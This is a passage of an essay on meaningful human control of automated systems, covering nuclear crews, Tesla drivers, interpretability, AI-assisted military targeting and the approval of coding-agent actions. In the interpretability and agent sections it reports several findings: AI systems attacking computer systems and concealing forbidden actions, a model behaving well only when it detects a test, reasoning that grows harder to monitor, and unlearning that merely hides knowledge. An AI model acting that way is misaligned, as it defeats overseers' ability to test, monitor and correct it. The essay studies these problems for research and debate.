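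### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Laboratory findings that students lose awareness may not hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

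Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that in the critical trials a valve in the pressure relief system did not close, while the computerised assistant kept working. Crews with a working assistant might well cope better with a broken valve, but the trials did not show what they would have done if the assistant itself had recommended a wrong step. That second situation is the one that matters for tracing, because it reveals whether operators still understand the automation well enough to catch its mistakes.

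They also object to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between the two. And the operators' own ratings did support the hypothesis, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the system did more.

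These objections weaken the study's conclusion, but they don't show that professional operators do lose awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already defended the measure, arguing that it detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. They also listed earlier studies in more realistic settings, with participants such as air traffic controllers and military personnel. Three of these studies had measured situation awareness, and none of the three found an effect. In another simulator experiment, from 2009, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in to support it when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and selected 17 probable cases for experts to examine. They report that the expected decline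 in performance did not occur.

Training may explain the difference from the laboratory, since licensed operators know their plant and Bainbridge's own argument implies that people who practise keep their skills. Working in crews may also help, because one member can notice what another misses. But crew work cannot be the whole explanation, because Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a small experiment in which participants, mostly engineers, worked alone. More automation made their routine work more efficient and again had no effect on awareness or on performance after a failure. Replying to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce from existing data how people will perform in them. If they are right, a designer cannot assume that the laboratory results hold for a reactor. The reactor results may also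 not hold for a car, where the operator is a single member of the public with no special training.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes, but its driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared partially automated driving with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. 19 of the studies took place on real roads. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do something else, such as texting or talking to a passenger.

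However, Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload. This does not fit well with the explanation that drivers look away because they have too little to do. Supervising the automation may itself be tiring, and one study gives this as the reason workload rose with the automation on. Or drivers may fill the time they gain with other things. The studies also do not all agree that drivers look away more. One found slightly longer glances at the touchscreen but no increase in the total time drivers spent looking away from the road.

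An experiment at Macquarie University, described in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), suggests that drivers do not choose safe moments to look away. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their situation awareness higher than those who drove by hand, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true of both hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

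For tracing, the mistaken self-rating is more worrying than the delay. Drivers who know they react more slowly can leave a larger gap or switch the automation off, but those who believe they are more alert than usual have no reason to do either. Because they misjudge themselves, they also misjudge what they and the car can do together. The study's lead author, George Nasser, points to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Nasser says the driver failed to intervene because he did not fully understand the system's limits.

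### What Tesla drivers report

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the tracking and tracing conditions to everyday driving in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They analysed 99 of 103 existing interviews with Tesla drivers in North America, leaving out four in German. The drivers had used two systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta). They used Autopilot, the older system, mostly on motorways. FSD Beta could also change lanes off the motorway, make turns and follow a route through a city, and Tesla was then offering it only to customers it had selected, partly by their safety scores.

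For tracking, the researchers examined what drivers said about four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. They checked whether each feature had behaved as Tesla's specifications describe, which they took to represent the manufacturer's expectations, and whether the driver had felt safe and trusted it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both tests in more than 80 per cent of the remarks about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent: some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, but others described cars that braked for no reason or failed to react to debris on the road. Sometimes a feature worked as specified and the driver still felt unsafe, for example when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

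For tracing, the researchers took the driver as the responsible person, because Tesla's instructions do. They derived three criteria from those instructions:

- knowledge, which meant keeping both hands on the wheel and staying alert;
- capability, which meant being ready to take corrective action; and
- moral awareness, which meant accepting responsibility for the car's operation.

The failures fell mainly under the first two. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, but 13 mentioned using only one, often with just enough pressure to register on the car's sensor. Some jiggled the wheel whenever a reminder appeared. Several admitted that they paid less attention on quiet or familiar motorways. Others said that automation made them more attentive, because they no longer had to make constant small corrections and could look further ahead. The Macquarie experiment makes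 these claims of greater attention hard to take at face value, though they may be true of some drivers.

The first criterion measures whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel, whereas tracing requires that they understand the car's limits. Drivers who take their hands off may understand those limits very well. Most of these drivers knew the rule and followed it selectively. The study is therefore better evidence that drivers do not behave as the manufacturer assumes when it assigns responsibility than that they fail to understand the car.

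Moral awareness was less affected. Nineteen drivers agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and no opposing theme emerged. One said that a crash would be his own fault, not Tesla's. Even if automation had weakened these drivers' sense of agency, they still accepted responsibility. But the researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so a few dissenters would not appear in the results. Another driver said that he would lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. That shows he understood the law, but he might still think the verdict unfair.

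Drivers reported paying more attention to FSD Beta than to Autopilot, although FSD Beta did more of the driving. The second premise predicts the opposite. When asked about their readiness to take corrective action, 28 drivers mentioned a difference between the systems. They typically said they were relaxed with Autopilot and ready to take over at any moment with FSD Beta. One driver described himself as "hyper aware" with FSD Beta. Another said he was less prepared with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes and he trusted it more. The type of road may explain part of the difference, since city streets require more attention than motorways whoever is driving.

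Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) had analysed the same interviews earlier in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They counted 54 remarks in which drivers felt safe while the car was accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping its lane. In 13 of these, the car was not doing what the driver wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could override it quickly, including one who almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Their sense of safety depended on their own readiness to intervene, which drivers said they let lapse when using Autopilot.

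Interviews like these can show what drivers believe about their role and why they bend the rules, which a camera in the car cannot, but they do not measure how often drivers look away or how late they react. The counts record only how many people mentioned something, so a driver who did not mention taking a hand off the wheel may still do it. People may also have described themselves as more careful than they are, especially on a video call with a researcher. The participants came mainly from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts. The interviewers did not ask directly about tracking or tracing, so Suryana and colleagues had to interpret answers to other questions. The interviews were also about older versions of both systems.

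### Autonomy or reliability

The comparison between Autopilot and FSD Beta suggests that drivers' attention depends less on how much a system does than on how reliable it seems. Drivers stay alert when a car attempts a great deal but often makes mistakes. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators stop checking systems that have worked well for a long time. The second premise is therefore too simple as a claim about autonomy alone.

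That correction does not help designers much. Improving tracking means, among other things, that the car brakes for debris and no longer brakes when nothing is there, and each improvement gives the driver one less reason to watch. So drivers supervising a car are likely to watch it less as its tracking improves, which is close to what must be true for the argument to work. Monitoring the driver's attention, or having the driver and the car share the steering, may slow this decline in attention.

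The premise that more automation makes operators less attentive is well supported where one person without special training supervises a system that chooses its own actions and seldom fails, as most drivers of partially automated cars do. It is doubtful for professional crews who know their plant well, although nobody has properly tested how such crews respond when the automation makes a mistake. There is also little evidence about engineers or managers who were never meant to watch the system from moment to moment.

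## More capable models and weaker human understanding

An engineer who never watches the road can still satisfy the tracing condition if they understand what the vehicle can do. The vehicle is easiest to understand when people have written the rules it follows. Many systems instead contain a model trained on examples, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually. Such a model may respond to morally important things that are hard to put into a rule, such as the way a child looks at a ball that has rolled into the road. But its makers may be unable to say what it responds to or how it will behave after the next update, and an operator who pays perfect attention does not remove this difficulty.

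### Matthias on learning machines

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in the 2004 article that named the responsibility gap. We normally hold the operator responsible if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. Both judgements assume that somebody could predict and control the machine's behaviour.

Matthias used several kinds of program to show how this assumption weakens. In a system of written rules, a programmer can read and correct each rule. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and people find out what that is mainly by testing. A system that learns by trial and error may keep learning while in use, so it has to make mistakes in the real world to improve. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for them. Society would have to stop using them,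 which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

Opacity and continued learning cause different problems. Testers can examine a network that nobody understands, as long as it stays the same. A machine that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in the tests, even if people can understand every rule in it. Developers of today's large models mostly release fixed versions and decide when to replace them, so they can test each version before releasing it. So Matthias's worry applies mainly when developers skip those tests, or when the people who use the system are not told that it has changed.

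A developer who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine can't blame the machine, just as someone who relies on a coin toss can't blame the coin. But the person tossing the coin knows both possible outcomes. A developer who has no idea what harm the machine might do lacks part of the understanding that tracing requires, even if they are willing to take the blame.

### Does responsiveness have to cost understanding?

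Emanuele Ratti gives an example from psychiatry in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A psychiatrist can help choose which features a model takes from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, and then explain the results in terms colleagues accept. A network that constructs its own features may find useful patterns, but it is hard to tell whether those patterns reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

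Ratti is replying to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that some computations are essentially opaque. Humphreys means that humans, by their nature, could not know all the elements of the process that matter to the result. He may be right about large networks, but tracing requires less knowledge than that, because a person can understand what a system can do without knowing every step behind it.

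The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers often don't have to give up accuracy to make a model people can understand. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and her colleagues built a model from three short rules about a person's age, sex and previous offences that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She reported that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the entries in the data are meaningful, as in a credit history.

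Rudin also gave a reason to expect this. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough for a person to follow. She warned against keeping an opaque model and adding a separate explanation of it. An explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases.

Rudin's argument is strongest where people have already organised the data. A camera image, by contrast, is a grid of colour values, and some process has to find a pedestrian in it before a readable rule can apply. Rudin thought interpretable models could handle images too, because her group had built classifiers that justify a label by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. But these classifiers still use a neural network to make the comparison, so a person can follow only part of the process.

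Recent work on neural networks gives her some support. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Researchers had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. (A neuron is a single unit of the network that becomes active in response to some inputs and not others.) Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. With these changes, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer.

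Other results are less favourable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons in language models to pick out harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so the loss in performance depended on the task. In its December 2025 post *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recalls predicting that a classifier built on interpretable features would cope better with data unlike its training data, but by and large it did not.

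The most capable language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model did something. This source of understanding is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

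None of these studies compared how well a readable system and an opaque one respond to moral reasons, so they cannot establish a general trade-off between tracking and tracing. Whether there is a trade-off probably depends on the task. If a decision rests on a few recorded facts, as bail decisions often do, a designer who prefers an opaque model should have to show that it does better. For recognising a child behind a parked car, there may be no readable system of similar ability, in which case the two requirements do conflict, at least until somebody builds one.

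### What researchers can explain so far

Many interpretability researchers hoped to avoid the choice by explaining opaque networks completely. They wanted to break a network into parts with a clear meaning and describe how the parts produce its behaviour, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network that has fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a set of distinct features.

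The second network only approximates the first. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced the error, but according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, it was unclear what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. The team now regards near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" and prefers narrower tasks on which it can check its progress.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. That work has become more pressing because Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

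Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two more copies of the model being studied. The first copy turns activations, the lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text, into a passage of English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the passage alone. Training rewards a close reconstruction, on the assumption that if the numbers can be recovered from the passage, it must describe what they encode.

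Anthropic tried the tool on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors who had the tool, but not the training data that produced the motive, identified it between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Auditors with other interpretability tools did so less than 3 per cent of the time. This is a clear improvement, but auditors with the new tool still usually failed.

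The passages can also be false. Anthropic found that the tool could name a specific king when the text had mentioned only his dynasty, although the general theme was usually right. That kind of error can be caught by reading the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. By December 2026 Anthropic was using such tools in monitors for deployed models, but Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

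Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the early evidence and can study neurons directly. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the units he counted in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

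Cammarata's and Hilton's figures may differ more than their beliefs do, because the two researchers are measuring different things. Labels for neurons don't explain how millions of them combine to produce one action, just as a list of every employee's job would not explain why a bank refused a particular loan.

### Showing that a system tracks anything relevant

Poor understanding also affects tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant moral reasons. Under this wording, a model that responded to all the right reasons would still be outside meaningful human control if nobody could show that it did.

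For an experiment published in 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that it would learn to detect the snow in the background. They showed 27 machine learning students how it had labelled ten pictures. It had mislabelled two, a husky in snow and a wolf without any, but ten students trusted it. After the researchers showed the students which parts of each picture had influenced the label, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

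Testers who do not suspect that a program relies on snow may never test it on a photograph of a husky in snow, and they cannot test every combination of features. Twenty features that are each present or absent give 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. If the testers knew that the program used only three of them, eight combinations would be enough. Without such knowledge, a larger test may only repeat the error. Ratti mentions networks that classify medical images as cancer or no cancer using non-medical information in the image. Testing such a network on more images with the same information would only improve its record.

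A model's good behaviour can depend on cues that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recounts that the model had become much better at detecting tests and behaved well when it detected one. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that detection, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Anthropic later used its translation tool on a coding test of whether a model takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files. The tool's passages indicated awareness of a test in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never mentioned it, compared with under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

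A model that passes such tests may be responding to signs that it is being tested instead of to the reasons against deleting somebody's files. Designers who compare an opaque model with a readable one should therefore credit each with only as much tracking as they can demonstrate. The opaque model may well be more responsive to reasons and still rank lower, because designers can demonstrate less of its tracking. Where this happens, opacity weakens both tracking and tracing, and money spent on understanding the model helps with both.

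### How much understanding tracing needs

The tracing condition mentions a system's capabilities and possible effects, but not its mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody discovered how it worked, and they could answer for their prescriptions because they knew the drug's benefits, doses and side effects.

Trials and exercises can also show a general most of what he or she must know about an autonomous weapon. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the general must know whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once, and an exercise can test this. Trials are less useful for finding out whether an enemy could interfere with the software. Changing a few pixels, too few for a person to notice, can make a network misclassify an image, and ordinary trials are unlikely to include such a change.

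If a vehicle completes *n* independent test crossings without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or one in a thousand after 3,000 crossings. This calculation assumes that crossings in service resemble those in the tests and that the vehicle stays the same. It also doesn't identify the conditions in which failures will occur. Without that information, a supervisor can do little with the overall rate. If they knew that failures happen in low sun, for example, they could slow the vehicle down in the evening.

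After an update, testers can no longer assume that the vehicle is the same, but knowledge of its mechanisms may help them decide where to look. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained language models with the same neurons in the original versions, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had introduced. They also examined methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who judged such a model by its wrong answers would underestimate what it can do.

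Knowing how a model works does not replace testing it, however. An engineer who could describe every neuron in a vehicle's vision system might still not know how the vehicle behaves in fog. People can also learn from a model through practice. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes work by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on concepts from the chess system AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to evaluate how fully. Supervisors might learn how a vehicle tends to behave by studying well-chosen cases in the same way, but grandmasters are unusually good learners, and streets are less orderly than chess games.

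A person can also meet the tracing requirement by being "in the position to understand" the system without yet understanding it, and being in that position depends partly on access. The tools that read activations require access to the inside of the model, which its developer has but a hospital using the model over the internet usually does not. The developer, however, may know little about the hospital's patients. For the model's actions to trace back to a doctor there, the developer would have to give her results from testing the model on patients like hers and tell her about each update before it took effect. She would also have to know that she will be held responsible for how she uses the model.

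## Systems that act faster than people can review

A person can understand a system well and accept responsibility for it but still have no time to review what it does. Some responses are needed sooner than anyone could approve them, while other actions could wait but are too numerous for anyone to examine. Requiring a person to approve each action, in order to keep someone responsible, delays urgent responses, as the one-second confirmation delayed braking for the pedestrian in the earlier example. When there are many actions, people tend to approve them out of habit.

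### Collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance systems that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss would be of little use if each pilot had to approve the manoeuvre first, because the aircraft might respond too late to save the people on board. Waiting could also disrupt the coordination between the two aircraft, since a turn that is safe if both aircraft manoeuvre may be dangerous while the other pilot is still deciding.

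Pilots therefore defer to the system by default. Policies made before the flight largely determine when they should override it, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding his own system.

The pilot's responsibility then depends on what he did earlier. Van den Hoven uses the term "meta-task responsibility" for users' duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do while using it. A pilot may leave the inspection to others, but if he could have had the system checked and did not, he may be responsible when it later locks him into a collision. The system can still respond fast and the outcome can still be traced to a person, so tracking and tracing need not conflict in the cockpit.

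It works partly because the task is narrow. Engineers can define a dangerous approach, there are few possible manoeuvres, and the pilot can expect the system to behave in flight as it did in tests. The check is harder when a system handles many kinds of situations or depends on information that may be out of date.

### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Within a month the figure had reached 13,000. The forces had help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that uses AI and runs on Palantir software.

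A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work on targeting at once, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention. If a careful review took one person an hour, a thousand reviews a day would require about 42 reviewers on duty at all times. More reviewers or fewer strikes would therefore make review possible, whereas extra pilots would not help in a collision emergency.

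On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 120 children. In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) traces the basic problem to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report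 that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

Even if Petraeus is right, that does not settle whether anyone had meaningful human control. A person who checked the recommendation against the same outdated record would have found no discrepancy, so their approval would have added nothing to tracking. Tracing would require someone who knew how old the records behind a recommendation might be and knew they would be accountable for relying on them. The published reports do not establish whether there was such a person.

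Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of the officials, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If so, leaders largely chose the pace. Some strikes are urgent, such as one on a missile about to launch, but there is usually time to check a recent photograph before striking a building that has stood in the same place for years.

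US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could improve tracking if the new checks draw on fresher information than the original record, but earlier experience gives little reason for confidence. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and no evidence that AI reduced it. Other things may have changed in the same period, so the increase does not show that AI caused the harm.

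### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Much better data exist on coding agents, which write and run software for a user and can delete files or expose passwords if something goes wrong. Few of their tasks are as urgent as avoiding a collision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an automatic result of its growing capability. For example, a developer could make a very capable agent stop and ask before every step. Waiting for approval would usually just take up the user's time, so it would not make the agent any less responsive to moral reasons. There are exceptions, such as an agent defending a hospital's network against an attack in progress.

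Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents built on Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had used it about 750 times.

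More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic thinks the more experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, took the same figures to mean that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

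Some of the increase is expected, since a user who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. So many users do follow the work to some extent, but the figures don't measure whether they would notice a dangerous command.

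Human involvement also seems to be lowest on the most complex tasks, where it is hardest to provide. On the simplest tasks, 87 per cent of tool calls (single actions such as running a command) had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and some agents may have had human reviewers whom Anthropic could not observe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

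To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers put a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt, but never ran it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed 6 that testers had refused.

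Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the classifier the default from 14 August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users would. This is a weaker explanation for the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because all the testers worked in the same setting, but testers who click through quickly also see more prompts, which may account for part of the fall. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of Cursor, another coding tool, also stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, though they give no measurements of this. Cursor now uses an automated reviewer as well, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats under it.

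When someone approves a command without thinking about it or knowing what it will do, the record of their approval can still make the action look traceable. Review can also fail when an attentive reviewer says no. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that an advisory review may record a rejection but leave the system able to carry out the action anyway. Approval gives a person control only if they understand the request and their refusal stops the action.

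In long sessions, asking a person to approve every command may be worse overall than using the classifier. The classifier responded better to the reasons against a destructive command, and little tracing is lost by replacing approvals that people give by reflex. But the classifier does not provide tracing itself, so somebody still has to understand what it lets through. Anthropic recommends that users continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

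### Oversight set in advance

Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests, but the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with an occasional decision about the whole task than with frequent small ones. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent figure does not measure how many dangers they caught.

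Baum and colleagues would build oversight around decisions of this kind. They start from the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring becomes less feasible as the system does more, and people are bad at it over long periods. So most of the supervisor's effort should go into planning and teaching before the work starts, and into learning after it ends.

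The research-group leader in their example, whose AI agent acts as her secretary, writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. Hers might include the following:

- **Purposes:** The agent answers routine messages and arranges meetings. When meetings compete for a slot, it follows an order of priority.
- **Limits:** It may not share students' personal information or accept invitations to travel.
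- **Considerations:** Where the rules do not settle a case, it should give weight to her duty to supervise students and to the confidentiality of unpublished work.
- **Conditions for handing back control:** It asks her when it is unsure, when a request is unusual or the stakes are high, and when its refusals start to fall mainly on one group.

She revises the agenda each time she inspects the agent's work.

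The agenda is meant to make the agent respond to distal reasons, which a person can miss when approving actions one at a time, even with full attention. Suppose the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it and whose work it concerns. There is a good reason to send each message like this, and the person might well have approved it. But after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed. The harm comes from the messages taken together, so she can prevent it only by setting a limit beforehand or by reviewing many actions at once.

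A human secretary would learn much of this from working in the group, and the leader could ask whether he understood why it mattered. Baum and colleagues think she cannot rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to write down her reasons. She can leave some out because her roles as supervisor and member of an institution supply many defaults, but she cannot reduce her reasons to a fixed list of rules. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. When she reviews a week of refusals and is troubled by how many students the agent has turned away, she may discover a commitment she had never thought to state.

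Inspection can have the same volume problem as approval. If the agent handles 40 items an hour in a 40-hour week, it makes 1,600 decisions, and she would need more than 13 hours to read them at 30 seconds each. Baum and colleagues therefore require tools that combine many actions into a form a person can understand. A table of refusals by type of sender would quickly show her the problem with the students. It would not show her a serious leak that happened only once, and if she read a random sample of 100 decisions, she would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

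Rare and serious actions therefore need a limit or prior approval. In Anthropic's data on agents, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. If that were true of her agent, it would ask her to approve about 13 decisions a week instead of 1,600, few enough for her to read each one. But nearly half of the tool calls there came from software engineering, and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. A secretary agent sends emails all day, so she would need a narrower condition, such as requiring approval only for messages with an unpublished manuscript attached.

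The system also has to hand back control when it should. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some ability to recognise when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. When the agent does hand back a decision, the person receiving it has not been following the work and may need time to understand the situation.

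### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the group leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the agent's work regularly, but a confidential draft still leaked through a new kind of exchange that she could not have foreseen. On the philosopher David Shoemaker's account, she has nothing to answer for, because the leak does not reflect poor judgement on her part and she had no opportunity at the time to act on the reasons against it.

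Baum and colleagues think she still owes her collaborator an answer. They rely on co-author Maximilian Kiener's distinction between two kinds of opportunity. She had no chance to stop this particular leak, but each time she wrote or revised the agenda, she could take precautions against leaks in general. Her role obliged her to take such precautions, and meeting that obligation did not end it. They call the result strict moral answerability, using "strict" in its legal sense, in which a person can be responsible without intention, recklessness or negligence.

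Being answerable in this sense means owing an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. She may be able to justify what the agent did, or admit it was wrong and show why blaming her would be unfair. If she can do neither, she may be blamed. Her collaborator is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the draft. If the agent disregarded a sound agenda, the company that supplied the agent must answer too. On Baum and colleagues' account, she and the company can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide between them.

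This closes one kind of responsibility gap but does not by itself satisfy the tracing condition. A group leader who badly misjudges what her agent can do is still answerable under Kiener's account, because she holds the role and had the chance to take precautions. The proposal does strengthen the moral part of tracing, since she knows in advance what she must answer for and to whom. Whether it strengthens the technical part depends on how much she learns about the agent from inspecting its work.

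### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. One concerns moral luck, which means that people's moral position can depend on things they do not control. For example, two group leaders might write identical agendas and inspect their agents equally carefully. If only one agent happens to receive the strange request that leads to a leak, only that agent's leader has to face an angry collaborator.

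They accept that their proposal shifts this luck but does not remove it, since chance now affects whether the agenda covered the cases that arose. But they deny that this turns bad luck into fault, because a leader who could not reasonably have anticipated a case has an excuse. They add that any role involves accepting some luck. This reply is reasonable as long as people can be asked to explain an outcome without automatically being blamed for it. It would fail in an organisation that punished whoever had to give the explanation.

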